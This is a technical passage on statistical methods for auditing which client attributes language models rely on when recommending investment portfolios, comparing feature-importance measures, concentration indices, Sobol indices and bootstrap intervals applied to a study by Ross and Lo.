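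Noise does not explain all the changes that came with search. In GPT-5.4 Mini, risk tolerance's share of importance for equities rose, whereas more noise should have lowered it. In GPT-5.4, liquid assets' share of importance for cash rose from 29.8% to 47.7%. More noise would probably have raised the shares of several numerical features rather than raising one so much.

Measuring effects in percentage points could separate the explanations directly. If search makes GPT-4o use more of the profile, the average allocation should differ more between young and old clients, or between those with short and long timelines. If search only adds noise, these differences should stay about the same, because random variation largely averages out over hundreds of clients. Repeating each query with search and fitting the surrogate to the average answers would also help, by removing much of the noise.

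Another check is to add columns of random numbers to the surrogate's inputs. *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, an example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, does this for a forest that predicts which Titanic passengers survived. The forest classified every passenger in the fitting data correctly, but only 81.4% of held-out passengers. Impurity decrease ranked a column of random numbers among the most important features. In an audit of investment advice, if a random column's share of total importance rose with web search, noise would be responsible for at least part of the change.

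### Permutation importance

Permutation importance avoids crediting features for noise by measuring how much they help to predict new answers. The researcher takes held-out clients, shuffles one column so that each client receives another client's value, and records how much the surrogate's error increases:

$$P_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(y_i - \hat{y}_i^{(j)}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(y_i - \hat{y}_i\right)^2$$

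Here $\hat{y}_i^{(j)}$ is the prediction for client $i$ after shuffling feature $j$. If the surrogate used an irrelevant feature only to fit noise, shuffling that feature should not worsen predictions for new clients on average. In scikit-learn's Titanic example, both random columns had a permutation importance near zero on held-out passengers. They ranked significantly higher on the data used to fit the model, so it is important to calculate permutation importance on new cases.

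Shuffling risk tolerance among the four clients gives half of them the wrong value on average. Each of those predictions is wrong by 60 points, so the mean squared error rises by ½ × 3,600 = 1,800. Shuffling age raises it by ½ × 100 = 50. Both figures are twice the impurity decrease, so the shares are again 97.3% and 2.7%. Scornet notes that the two measures agree in this way whenever the rule is additive and the features are independent. Permutation importance therefore removes the importance that impurity decrease gives to noise, but it still makes a 10-point effect look small.

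Permutation importance can also be unreliable when the signal is weak. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, the average permutation importance of irrelevant features was close to zero, but it varied widely between runs for features with many categories. A standard forest ranked the one relevant feature first in 93% of runs when its effect was strongest, but in only 19% when it was weakest, which is about the rate expected by chance. A forest that selects features with a statistical test and draws its samples without replacement did so in 99% and 37% of runs. These problems should matter more for small asset classes with a low $R^2$ than for equities.

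### Corrected versions of impurity decrease

Li and colleagues kept impurity decrease but calculated it on different clients. They first showed that the importance of feature $j$ in one tree equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{ij}\, y_i$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the total change in client $i$'s predicted allocation at splits on feature $j$. For example, the prediction for the aggressive young client starts at the overall average of 55%, rises by 30 points at the split on risk tolerance and rises by another 5 at the split on age. Multiplying each client's change at the risk-tolerance split by that client's allocation and averaging gives (−30 × 30 − 30 × 20 + 30 × 90 + 30 × 80)/4 = 900, as before.

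Each tree in a forest normally leaves out about 37% of the clients, and Li and colleagues apply the formula to those clients instead. If a split only fitted noise, its changes in prediction are unrelated to those clients' answers, and the products average about zero. In a simulation with yes/no outcomes and deep trees, their method raised the rate at which relevant features outranked irrelevant ones from 12% to 76%. With numerical outcomes and very heavy noise, it raised the rate from 9% to 52%, barely better than chance. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers another correction, which removes the advantage of features with many categories and takes almost no longer to compute than the standard measure.

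Li and Melikechi propose adding a tiny random number to each categorical value, so that categorical features allow as many splits as continuous ones. In simulations with 200 cases and 50 features, half continuous and half binary, this raised the rate at which relevant features outranked irrelevant ones from 80% to 94% when the features were independent and their effects linear. However, the method would only partly solve the problem for the question about web search. Risk tolerance would get a fairer share of the importance that comes from fitting noise, but irrelevant features would still get some, so noisier answers could still lower FC.

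### Correlated features remain a problem

If savings and liquid assets are nearly identical, a surrogate that splits on savings will predict new answers well even if the language model responds only to liquid assets. Testing on held-out clients would therefore not reveal that the surrogate splits on the wrong feature.

Permutation importance has a separate problem when features are correlated. Shuffling savings but not liquid assets creates impossible clients, such as those with no savings and millions in liquid assets. The surrogate has never seen such combinations, so its predictions for them are arbitrary, and part of the measured importance comes from those predictions. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation methods are misleading when researchers combine correlated features with flexible models, such as random forests.

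*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) develops a conditional version of permutation importance to reduce the bias towards correlated features. In an audit, this would mean shuffling savings only among clients with similar liquid assets. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes related methods, including one that replaces a feature with a synthetic copy that preserves its correlations with the others. Another option is to remove the feature and refit the model, which *TRIP* (2025) describes as more robust but potentially very demanding in computation. With 1,000 clients and about a dozen attributes, refitting would take little computation.

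These methods measure what a feature adds beyond the others, so they can hide a strong response to wealth. If savings and liquid assets carry almost the same information, the surrogate loses little accuracy when either one is missing, and both may appear unimportant. Shuffling the two columns together would measure the importance of wealth as a whole, but would not show which of the two the language model uses.

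## Feature importance from standardised regression coefficients

When a ridge regression predicted held-out answers better than a random forest, Ross and Lo took each feature's importance from its standardised coefficient. An ordinary regression coefficient is the change in the predicted answer when a feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The standardised coefficient is the change when the feature rises by one standard deviation:

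$$\beta_j = b_j s_j$$

Here $b_j$ is the ordinary coefficient of feature $j$ and $s_j$ is the feature's standard deviation. Statisticians often also divide the result by the standard deviation of the answers, as *Uncertainty ranking* does in the documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for analysing uncertainty. Dividing every coefficient by the same number does not change the importance shares.

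In the regression for the four clients, the ordinary coefficients are 60 for risk tolerance and −10 for age. Half the clients are aggressive and half are old, so each column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the coefficients by this gives standardised coefficients of 30 and −5 points. Importance ignores the sign, so risk tolerance has a share of 30/35 = 85.7% and age has 5/35 = 14.3%, compared with 97.3% and 2.7% under impurity decrease. The regression and the tree make identical predictions for these clients, so the shares differ only because the two methods measure importance differently.

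### Squared and unsquared effects

If the features are independent, the variance of a linear surrogate's predictions is the sum of the squared standardised coefficients:

$$V[\hat{y}] = \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

For the four clients this is 900 + 25 = 925, the same two contributions as the tree produced. Impurity decrease measures the variance each feature accounts for, so a forest's shares follow $\beta_j^2$, while a ridge regression's shares follow $|\beta_j|$. The two sets of shares agree only when a single feature matters or when all the features that matter have effects of equal size.

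Ross and Lo chose between the two surrogates separately for each asset class and each language model, so the shares they report may be on two different scales. In the four-client example, switching from the tree to the regression would lower FC from 0.95 to 0.76 even though the language model's answers stay the same.

This could affect the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Risk tolerance has 88.2% of the importance for equities in GPT-4o, a figure that probably comes from a forest of deep trees, and 55.3% in GPT-5.4. If the second figure came from a ridge regression, squaring the coefficients would raise it to about 60% if one other feature held all the remaining importance, and to about 93% if nine others shared it equally. In that case, GPT-5.4 could rely on risk tolerance as heavily as GPT-4o does. This objection does not apply if both figures came from forests.

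Researchers disagree about whether to square the coefficients. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) argues against squaring with an example from the psychologist Richard Darlington. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and receives the value of each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the payoff is also twice as large (0.894 against 0.447). But squaring the correlations attributes 80% of the variance to the dime and 20% to the nickel, which makes the dime seem four times as important.

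The case for squaring the coefficients is that the squared effects of independent attributes add up. If risk tolerance has a standardised coefficient of 30 points and nine other independent attributes have 5 points each, risk tolerance has 40% of the unsquared importance and 80% of the squared importance. The squared share describes the differences between clients better, because the effects of the other nine rarely all point the same way. Together they give the recommendations a standard deviation of only 15 points, half of what risk tolerance produces. But squaring also makes each of the nine look trivial, with a share of about 2%. The unsquared effect of age is therefore the better test of whether the language model ignores age, while the squared share of risk tolerance is the better measure of how well risk tolerance alone accounts for the portfolios.

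### Slovic's two stockbrokers

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Paul Slovic (1968), a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, compared the two scales in a study of two young stockbrokers who rated hypothetical companies. Broker A chose 11 factors from the reports of Standard & Poor's, a financial information company, including dividend yield, near-term prospects, several earnings trends and the price/earnings ratio (the share price divided by earnings per share). Slovic gave each factor two levels, such as high or low. Every combination would have required 2,048 companies, so he used a fractional design with 128.

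The brokers rated the companies at home from a notebook, spending about ten hours each over three weeks. They rated each stock from 1, a strong recommendation not to buy, to 9, a strong recommendation to buy, according to how likely its price was to rise substantially in the next 6–12 months. Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.32.

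Six factors had a statistically significant effect of their own on Broker A's ratings and seven on Broker B's. Slovic measured each effect by its magnitude, which was the difference between the average ratings at the factor's two levels, and by ω² (omega squared), an estimate of the share of the variance in the ratings that the factor accounted for. Because each factor had two equally common levels, the magnitudes are proportional to unsquared standardised coefficients, and ω² roughly follows their squares. The table shows Broker A's six factors.

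| Factor | Magnitude of effect (rating points) | Share of variance (ω²) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term prospects | 2.17 | 33.4% |
| Price/earnings ratio | 1.64 | 19.0% |
| Quarterly earnings trend | 1.49 | 15.6% |
| Support trend (recent low prices) | 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Past year's performance | 0.43 | 1.3% |
| Profit margin trend | 0.36 | 0.9% |

Near-term prospects moved Broker A's ratings five times as much as the past year's performance did, but the ω² for near-term prospects was about 26 times as large. The yearly earnings trend influenced Broker B's ratings most, with a magnitude of 2.11 points and an ω² of 29.9%.

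After the ratings, Slovic asked each broker to divide 100 points among the factors according to how much each factor had influenced him. Broker A's weights were very close to the shares based on magnitude, and Broker B's were less close. The shares based on ω² were far from both brokers' weights and exaggerated the gap between the major and minor factors. Slovic concluded that the magnitude of effect was the better measure, to the extent that experts have insight into their own judgements.

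That condition is a weak point. Broker A had given an elaborate reason for including every factor, yet five of the 11 had no significant effect of their own on his ratings. Someone dividing 100 points among 11 factors may also hesitate to give most of them almost nothing, which would favour the unsquared index however the broker had weighted the factors in his ratings. And two brokers are too few to show which scale most experts have in mind by "importance".

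The choice of index also changed Slovic's conclusions about interactions. Broker A, for instance, took a high dividend yield as a good sign when profit margins were falling and as a bad sign when they were rising. Significant interactions accounted for 7% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and 5% in Broker B's. Measured by magnitude, the same interactions made up 27% and 19% of all significant effects. Slovic thought percentages of variance had led earlier researchers to believe that people mostly add up facts one by one.

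Some of these interactions may be due to chance, because Slovic tested all 55 pairs of factors and two or three would pass a 5% test by luck. But two of them appeared in both brokers' ratings in almost identical form, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Sobol indices as a common scale

A researcher can square the standardised coefficients of a ridge regression to compare its feature importances with those of a forest. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, explains that when features are uncorrelated, these squares sum exactly to the explained variance and several competing measures of importance agree.

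Dividing each square by the variance of the answers gives the first-order Sobol index, provided that the language model's rule is linear and the features are independent. The index has a more general definition that does not require a linear rule:

$$S_j = \frac{V\left[E(y \mid x_j)\right]}{V[y]}$$

The researcher calculates the average answer at each value of the feature, takes the variance of those averages, and divides it by the variance of all the answers. In the four-client example, the answers average 25% for the conservative clients and 85% for the aggressive ones. These averages have a variance of 900 and all the answers have a variance of 925, so the index for risk tolerance is 900/925, or 97.3%.

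A first-order index leaves out interactions. In the earlier example where age mattered only for aggressive clients, risk tolerance accounts for 900 of the total variance of 950, age for 25 and their interaction for the remaining 25, so the first-order indices are 94.7% for risk tolerance and 2.6% for age. A feature's *total* index also includes all its interactions, which gives 97.4% for risk tolerance and 5.3% for age. According to *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2024), modellers need total indices when deciding which inputs they can hold fixed, and the usual formulas assume independent inputs. Age's two indices equal its shares in the two possible trees, so a forest's share for age falls between them in this example and depends on how often the trees split on age first.

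*Computing Global Sensitivity Measures from Given Samples* explains how to estimate first-order indices from existing inputs and outputs by smoothing the outputs against one input at a time. Ross and Lo could do this with the answers they already have by averaging the equity allocations at each level of risk tolerance, then at each of the 11 ages, and so on for the other inputs. The results would all be on the same scale, whichever surrogate predicted better.

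This would also help test the web-search result. In the earlier example of a language model that used only risk tolerance, noisier answers cut that attribute's share in a forest from 90% to 69%. The first-order index would fall by the same amount because it is a share of total variance. But dividing each index by the sum of the indices removes most of the noise. With 1,000 clients and the nine other attributes in Ross and Lo's table, chance differences between the averages would add up to a variance of about 80, so risk tolerance would keep about 92% of the importance. If its share still fell sharply with web search, GPT-4o would probably be using more of the profile.

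### What one-hot coding does to the coefficients

Ross and Lo standardise the numerical columns but describe no scaling of the one-hot columns. If those columns remain zeros and ones, their coefficients measure the effect of a change from 0 to 1 rather than a change of one standard deviation. Gelman (2007) points out in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* that going from 0 to 1 on a column split evenly between zeros and ones is a change of two standard deviations, so the usual practice compares a large change in a yes/no feature with a small change in a numerical one. He proposes dividing numerical features by two standard deviations instead of one.

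For the four clients, standardising age but leaving risk tolerance as zeros and ones gives coefficients of 60 for risk tolerance and 5 for age, which raises risk tolerance's share from 85.7% to 92.3%. In Ross and Lo's study, the same approach would raise the shares of risk tolerance, timeline, experience, education and marital status relative to those of age, income, savings, debt and dependents.

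When an attribute has several categories, the researcher must also decide how to combine the weights of its columns. For example, suppose risk tolerance has one column for conservative clients and one for aggressive clients, and a ridge regression with a negligible penalty gives them weights of −30 and +30. If the researcher adds the absolute weights, risk tolerance has an importance of 60. If each group is then split in two, making four equally common labels, and the language model treats both conservative labels alike and both aggressive labels alike, the weights become −30, −30, +30 and +30. The importance doubles to 120, although the recommendations have not changed.

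The remedy is to treat the weights as the values of a single feature and take their standard deviation, which is 30 in both cases. The result doesn't depend on how finely the researcher divides the categories. Gelman similarly summarises the weights for four ethnic groups as one coefficient in a model that predicts which New York apartments have rodents.

### What the ridge penalty does to them

Because the ridge penalty shrinks standardised, uncorrelated features equally, it cancels out of their importance shares. It does not cancel if some columns remain as zeros and ones. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that in the absence of noise the penalty then multiplies the coefficient by

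$$\frac{n\,q(1-q)}{n\,q(1-q) + \lambda}$$

where $q$ is the proportion of ones. With 1,000 clients and a $\lambda$ of 100, a standardised feature keeps 91% of its coefficient. An unscaled column keeps 71% if half the clients have a 1, and only 47% if a tenth do. The penalty therefore offsets part of the advantage of unscaled columns, and affects rare categories the most. In the example of risk tolerance and age, it would bring the 92.3% down to 90.4%. Standardising every column, including the zeros and ones, makes the shrinkage equal again.

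Correlated features cause a different distortion. If liquid assets and savings have a correlation of 0.97, as they might in Ross and Lo's profiles, and the language model responds only to liquid assets, a ridge regression with the same $\lambda$ would give savings about 38% of their joint importance. OpenTURNS warns that the standardised coefficient is not a valid measure of importance when inputs depend on each other. One alternative it mentions, LMG (after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold), averages each feature's added contribution to $R^2$ over every order in which the features could enter the regression. Here, LMG would give savings an even larger share, about 47%.

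Grömping defends this sharing for observational data, where one variable may act on the outcome through another. The defence is weaker in an audit, because the researcher wants to know which stated facts the language model responded to.

Ridge regressions are much less prone than deep trees to assign importance to features because of noise, but even an irrelevant feature's absolute coefficient will average more than zero. If the surrogate misses a typical answer by 8 points and there are 1,000 clients, an irrelevant numerical feature will have an absolute standardised coefficient of about 0.2 points by chance. Alongside a leading feature with a coefficient of 30, ten such features would account for 6% of the total importance if the coefficients are not squared, and less than 0.1% if they are.

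### How the range of the profiles changes the shares

A standardised coefficient depends on how much the feature varies in the sample as well as on how the language model responds to it. Suppose the researcher replaces "conservative" and "aggressive" with closer labels, such as "moderate" and "moderately aggressive", and the recommended equity share now differs by 20 points instead of 60. The standardised coefficient for risk tolerance falls from 30 to 10, while the one for age stays at 5. Risk tolerance's squared share drops from 97.3% to 100/125 = 80%, and its unsquared share from 85.7% to 66.7%. The language model's rule hasn't changed, and its recommended equity shares for conservative and aggressive clients would still differ by 60 points.

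Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, rejected standardised coefficients as measures of effect in epidemiology. The central problem, explained in University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients*, is that these coefficients mix the relationship between two variables with the variance each happens to have in the sample. A risk factor can look weak just because most people in the study had similar exposure to it.

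The objection is weaker for comparisons between models tested on the same sample. Ross and Lo gave all four language models the same clients, so the range of the profiles cannot explain why risk tolerance has a larger share in one model than in another. The range does affect comparisons between attributes, such as risk tolerance and age, and comparisons with other audits. Agliata and Hasso, for example, used different labels and only three ages.

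Gelman accepts that standardising does not solve the problems of causal inference or of comparing datasets, but defends it as a routine starting point because raw coefficients can mislead even more. In his regression of Americans' party identification, the raw coefficients were −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for parents' party. But parents' party was measured on a scale with several points, and a typical difference between a low and a high value was 3.4 points. Rescaling by that difference raised its coefficient to 1.66, well above the coefficient for being Black in size.

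Some statisticians prefer the raw coefficient when a variable has a natural scale. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, attributes this view to the political scientist Christopher Achen, and concludes that no importance measure yet has a convincing theoretical basis. Portfolio percentages have a natural scale, so an audit can report that going from conservative to aggressive adds 60 percentage points to equities and that going from age 30 to age 60 removes 10. The reader can judge whether it is fair to compare those two changes.

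The spacing of the values matters too. Savings in Ross and Lo's profiles take 15 different values up to $8,192,000, which matches a scale that starts at $1,000, doubles 13 times and also includes zero. Debt fits the same pattern, with 13 values and 11 doublings to $2,048,000. If the 15 savings levels are equally common, their standard deviation is about $2.2 million, and the 80% of clients with savings of about $1 million or less are all within half a standard deviation of each other.

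A language model might reasonably change the equity allocation by the same amount each time savings double, whether from $8,000 to $16,000 or from $4 million to $8 million. If it did, a ridge regression on dollars would find only 69% of the true standardised effect, or 48% after squaring. A forest splits by thresholds, so it would not have this problem. If the effect of savings were large, the forest would probably predict better and Ross and Lo would have selected it. A small effect might not change the selection, and the ridge regression would then make the language model look less sensitive to wealth than it is. Using the logarithm of savings instead of the dollar amount would largely correct this.

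## Turning importance shares into a verdict of one feature or many

Once the researcher has an importance share for each feature, a rule is still needed to decide whether the language model relies on one feature or many. Ross and Lo use FC, which they adapted from the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration. If $s_j$ is the importance share of feature $j$ and there are $k$ features,

$$FC = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2 = \frac{1}{k} + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(s_j - \frac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

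The last sum measures how unequal the shares are.

The inverse, 1/FC, is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of equally important features. For example, five features with equal shares have an FC of 0.2, and 1/0.2 is 5. GPT-4o's FC of 0.780 for equities corresponds to about 1.3 features, and its FC of 0.683 for cash corresponds to about 1.5.

### What FC adds to the largest share

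When one feature dominates, FC is almost the square of that feature's share. For GPT-4o's equities, FC was 0.780, and it would have risen only to 0.792 if a single other feature had held the remaining 11.8% of the importance. A high FC therefore adds little information beyond the largest share.

Intermediate FC values are more ambiguous. FC is 0.50 when two features each have half the importance, but also when one feature has 70% and ten others have 3% each. The effective number of features is 2 in both cases, although only the first case has two important features. Reporting the two or three largest shares alongside FC would distinguish them.

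The effective number of features also depends on the formula. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same kind of shares to explain single predictions, but measures their entropy, $-\sum_j s_j \ln s_j$. Entropy is zero when one feature has all the importance and $\ln k$ when $k$ features share it equally, so its exponential is also an effective number of features. If eight features divided GPT-4o's remaining 11.8% equally, FC would be 0.780 as reported, but the effective number would be 1.8 using entropy instead of 1.3 using FC, because entropy gives small shares more weight.

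FC can also be high when a second attribute matters a good deal. The table covers the case where two independent yes/no attributes each split the clients in half and their effects add. The last row is the four-client example.

| Effect of the stronger attribute compared with the weaker | FC from a regression | FC from a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Twice as large | 0.556 | 0.680 |
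| Three times as large | 0.625 | 0.820 |
| Six times as large | 0.755 | 0.947 |

If risk tolerance moved equities by 60 points and age moved them by 20, few people would say the language model ignored age. But a forest would still give an FC of 0.820, higher than GPT-4o's 0.780.

### One attribute in several columns

FC falls when an attribute's importance is split across several columns. A share of 0.88 in a single column contributes 0.774 to FC, but the same share spread evenly over four category columns contributes only 4 × 0.22², or 0.194. The effective number of features would rise from about 1.3 to about 5, and a language model that relied almost entirely on risk tolerance could appear to use many attributes.

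The same arithmetic applies to company mergers, where combining two firms with shares $a$ and $b$ raises the index by $2ab$, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. Four columns with shares of 0.22 each form six pairs. When the researcher combines all four columns, each pair adds 0.097, which accounts for the full increase from 0.194 to 0.774.

Ross and Lo's published FC figures fit a calculation that treats risk tolerance as one feature, although their description implies four. They write that they one-hot encode categorical attributes and that $k$ is the number of features after this step, so risk tolerance should have four columns and FC should be the sum of the squared shares of all columns. For GPT-4o's cash allocations, risk tolerance has a share of 82.4%. Squaring the whole share gives 0.679, close to the reported FC of 0.683, while splitting it evenly over four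 columns would contribute 0.170. The equity figures fit an undivided share just as closely.

One column could hold nearly all of the importance, but for equities it would have to hold at least 87.5 of the 88.2 percentage points. A single column separates only one level of risk tolerance from the other three, so GPT-4o would have to treat those three almost alike. Ross and Lo more likely added up the four columns' importance shares before squaring, or coded risk tolerance as one column with values from 1 to 4. This is an inference from their tables, since the paper describes neither step.

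The grouping also affects what counts as a low FC. A language model that gave equal weight to the ten attributes in Ross and Lo's table would have an FC of 0.10 if the researcher counted attributes. If the researcher counted columns instead, and each categorical attribute's share were split evenly across its columns, FC would be about 0.06, equivalent to 16 equally weighted features.

Researchers commonly treat several columns as one attribute in two ways, and *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) uses both. It removes the whole group of columns at once in permutation tests, and it sums the importances within each group for methods whose importances add up. Summing suits impurity decrease, because reductions in variance add up. For a regression, the standard deviation of the attribute's combined effect is a better choice.

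Grouping does not remove every effect of encoding. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, also sum the columns for an attribute such as race, but they found that binning or merging an attribute's values differently can change its importance. In one person's income prediction, replacing exact age with 12 equal-width bands cut the weight of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first place to fifth, with the same classifier. Auditors should therefore report how they divided each attribute into values as well as how they combined the columns.

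### Reading R² and FC together

Ross and Lo diagnose heuristic collapse when $R^2$ and FC are both high, but they set no threshold for either. The Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated when its concentration index exceeds 1,800 out of 10,000, which is 0.18 on the scale of FC. This threshold would make little sense for importance shares, because a language model that weighed five facts equally would have an FC of 0.20 and count as highly concentrated. Regulators based the threshold on law and experience with mergers, raised it in 2010, and later returned to the original.

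*The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* explains that in the Cournot model, a standard model of competition between a few firms, the index is related to the gap between price and marginal cost. No comparable theory connects FC to the quality of advice.

Setting a threshold for FC requires rules whose behaviour is already known. Ross and Lo do not report applying their method to answers from a known formula, so their paper does not show what FC would be for a rule that weighs, say, five facts. The four clients are a small benchmark of this kind. The rule for these clients has an $R^2$ of 1 and an FC of 0.947 or 0.755, depending on the surrogate. Under Ross and Lo's reading, it would probably count as heuristic collapse, although it uses age for every client.

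### How uncertain FC is

Ross and Lo test whether web search significantly changed diversification, similarity and rounding, but they give no margin of error for FC or the importance shares, so small changes in these are hard to interpret. For example, they report that FC for equities rose marginally with web search in both GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, but risk tolerance's share in Nano fell from 68.9% to 61.8%. FC could have risen in Nano only if another feature held at least about 29% of the importance with search, and the paper does not list the second most important features.

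A bootstrap would estimate the margin of error. The researcher draws 1,000 clients at random, with replacement, from the original 1,000, then refits the surrogate and recalculates FC. After a few hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the FC values form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

In *Do machine learning models really encode cross-cultural lifestyle-health differences?*, Takaoka, Ruban and colleagues (2026) used resampling to estimate intervals for importance shares based on impurity decrease. Their forest predicted obesity in Indian students from features that included body mass index, which defines obesity. With 200 resamples of 385 students, body mass index had an importance share of 0.91, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.92. Squaring the ends gives 0.71 to 0.85, so FC can be uncertain by more than 0.1 even when one feature defines the answer. An audit of 1,000 clients should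 have a narrower interval, but a difference of a few hundredths between two language models could still be due to chance.

The repeated clients can cause errors if the researcher chooses between a forest and a ridge regression again on each bootstrap sample. Cross-validation may then put copies of the same client in both the fitting and testing data, which favours a model that memorises. Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues (2025), in *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference*, simulated 1,000 cases and compared an overfitted forest with a regression of the correct form. On a bootstrap sample, the forest wrongly appeared better, with an error score of 22.8% against 23.9%. On 632 cases drawn without replacement, the regression correctly appeared better, with 23.7% against 24.0%. In an audit, this mistake would favour forests, which tend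 to give a dominant attribute a larger share than regressions do.

Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids the problem. The interval that Ohlendorff and colleagues propose would be, for FC,

$$FC \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}}\;S$$

where $n$ is the number of clients, $m$ is the number in each subsample and $S$ is the typical distance (the root mean square) between a subsample's FC and the FC for all clients. The multiplier $t$ depends on the number of subsamples and is 2.06 for 25 of them. With 500 of the 1,000 clients in each subsample, the square root equals 1, so an $S$ of 0.02 would give a margin of about 0.04. Their proof covers estimates that behave like averages in large samples, and FC from a random forest may not be one, so a researcher should first test the interval on simulated answers.

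Permutation importance needs similar care when the researcher calculates it on the clients each tree leaves out. Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, note that a forest already resamples its data, so after a second round of resampling a tree can leave out one copy of a client but train on another. The proportion of clients truly absent from a tree's training data falls from 36.8% to 16.4%. They recommend subsampling without replacement.

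To test the effect of web search, the researcher should use the same subsample of clients in both conditions and calculate the interval for the difference in FC. None of these intervals would correct a bias in the importance measure or show what would happen with a different prompt.

### One attribute per asset class, several across the portfolio

Ross and Lo calculate FC separately for each asset class. Every class can depend mainly on one attribute while the portfolio as a whole depends on several, because the leading attribute may differ between classes. Consider an invented language model that follows this rule, with each attribute splitting the clients in half independently of the others:

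| Asset class | Recommended share | Depends on | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 30% or 70% | Risk tolerance | 400 |
| Cash | 5% or 15% | Liquid assets | 25 |
| 529 plan | 0% or 10% | Education goal | 25 |
| Bonds | The remainder | All three | 450 |

FC computed from shares of variance is 1 for equities, cash and the 529 plan, and 0.80 for bonds. All four results look like heuristic collapse, even though the language model uses three facts about every client.

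There are at least two ways to calculate FC for the whole portfolio, and they lead to different verdicts. If we add up the variance across the four classes, risk tolerance accounts for 800 of the total 900, which gives an FC of 0.80 and an effective 1.3 attributes. If we instead average the importance shares, so that each class counts equally, risk tolerance gets 47% and the other two attributes get 26% each, which gives an FC of 0.36 and an effective 2.8 attributes. The first calculation shows what moves most of the money, while the second comes closer to counting the attributes that control some part of the portfolio.

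Ross and Lo publish only the leading share for each class, but that is enough to set limits on the equally weighted average. For GPT-4o without web search, the average share of risk tolerance must be between 51% and 54%. For GPT-5.4, four different attributes lead in at least one class, and the average share of risk tolerance is between 20% and 34%. The two ranges are far apart, even though the calculation gives target-date funds as much weight as equities and may mix shares from forests and regressions.

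### A one-feature surrogate and effects in percentage points

A more direct test is to fit a second surrogate that uses only risk tolerance and compare its $R^2$ with that of the full surrogate. For equities, this surrogate can predict the average allocation at each of the four risk tolerance levels. If its $R^2$ on held-out clients were 0.87, compared with 0.882 for the full surrogate, the other attributes would add almost nothing to the prediction. If it were 0.70, they would add about 18 percentage points of explained variance.

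In *xplainfi*, a paper describing a software package for measuring feature importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) call this approach leave-one-covariate-in. They consider it rarely useful because it only measures the association between one feature and the outcome. This is a serious limitation when features are correlated, since a feature may get credit for another's effect. It matters less in an audit with independent attributes, provided the researcher treats all the columns for risk tolerance as one group.

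The comparison is also less sensitive to noise than FC. In the earlier example of a language model that used only risk tolerance, extra noise alone cut FC from about 0.81 to 0.48. The same noise would lower the highest $R^2$ either surrogate could reach by the same amount, so the gap between them would stay at zero, correctly showing that the language model still used only risk tolerance.

If the full surrogate can represent interactions, the gap includes them. In the example where age mattered only for aggressive clients, the gap would be 5.3% of the variance, the same as age's total index.

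However, $R^2$ is still a share of variance, so a small gap can hide an effect that matters to clients, such as the 10-point effect of age among the four clients. The researcher should also report each attribute's effect in percentage points, with a margin of error. Ross and Lo's sample is large enough for this. If equity allocations have a standard deviation of 25 points and the surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.882, then after accounting for the other attributes, comparing 500 younger and 500 older clients would measure the average effect of age to within about one point.

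## Checks against known weights, changed inputs and the model's own explanations

A fitted effect can have a narrow margin of error and still come from the surrogate rather than the language model. Testing for this requires evidence from outside the surrogate. Researchers have gathered such evidence by training language models to follow weights chosen in advance, changing one attribute at a time, and asking language models which attributes mattered.

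### Recovering weights that researchers chose

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented agents, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differed on the same five numerical attributes, such as the floor area and ceiling height of a condo. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the agent chose the option with the higher score:

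$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to a common range. The training data contained 50 choices for each agent, 5,000 in all, but not the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then gave each model 50 new decisions per agent and estimated its weights by logistic regression on the differences between the two options. The estimated weights correlated with the chosen ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

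Correlations this high require both that the models learned the weights and that the regression recovered what they had learned. The correlations may fall short of 1 because the models learned imperfectly, but estimating five weights from 50 choices also leaves considerable sampling error. In addition, the overall size of an agent's weights cannot be inferred from its choices, because doubling all five weights would leave every choice the same, but this alone would lower the highest possible correlation only to about 0.98.

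The test favours the surrogate because the regression had the same form as the rule. The agents compared weighted sums of five attributes, and the regression fitted a weighted sum of the differences in those attributes. In an audit of investment advice, the regression may not match the form of the model's rule. If the researchers had trained in an interaction, such as a ceiling height that mattered only in small condos, the same regression would have returned a single averaged weight for ceiling height.

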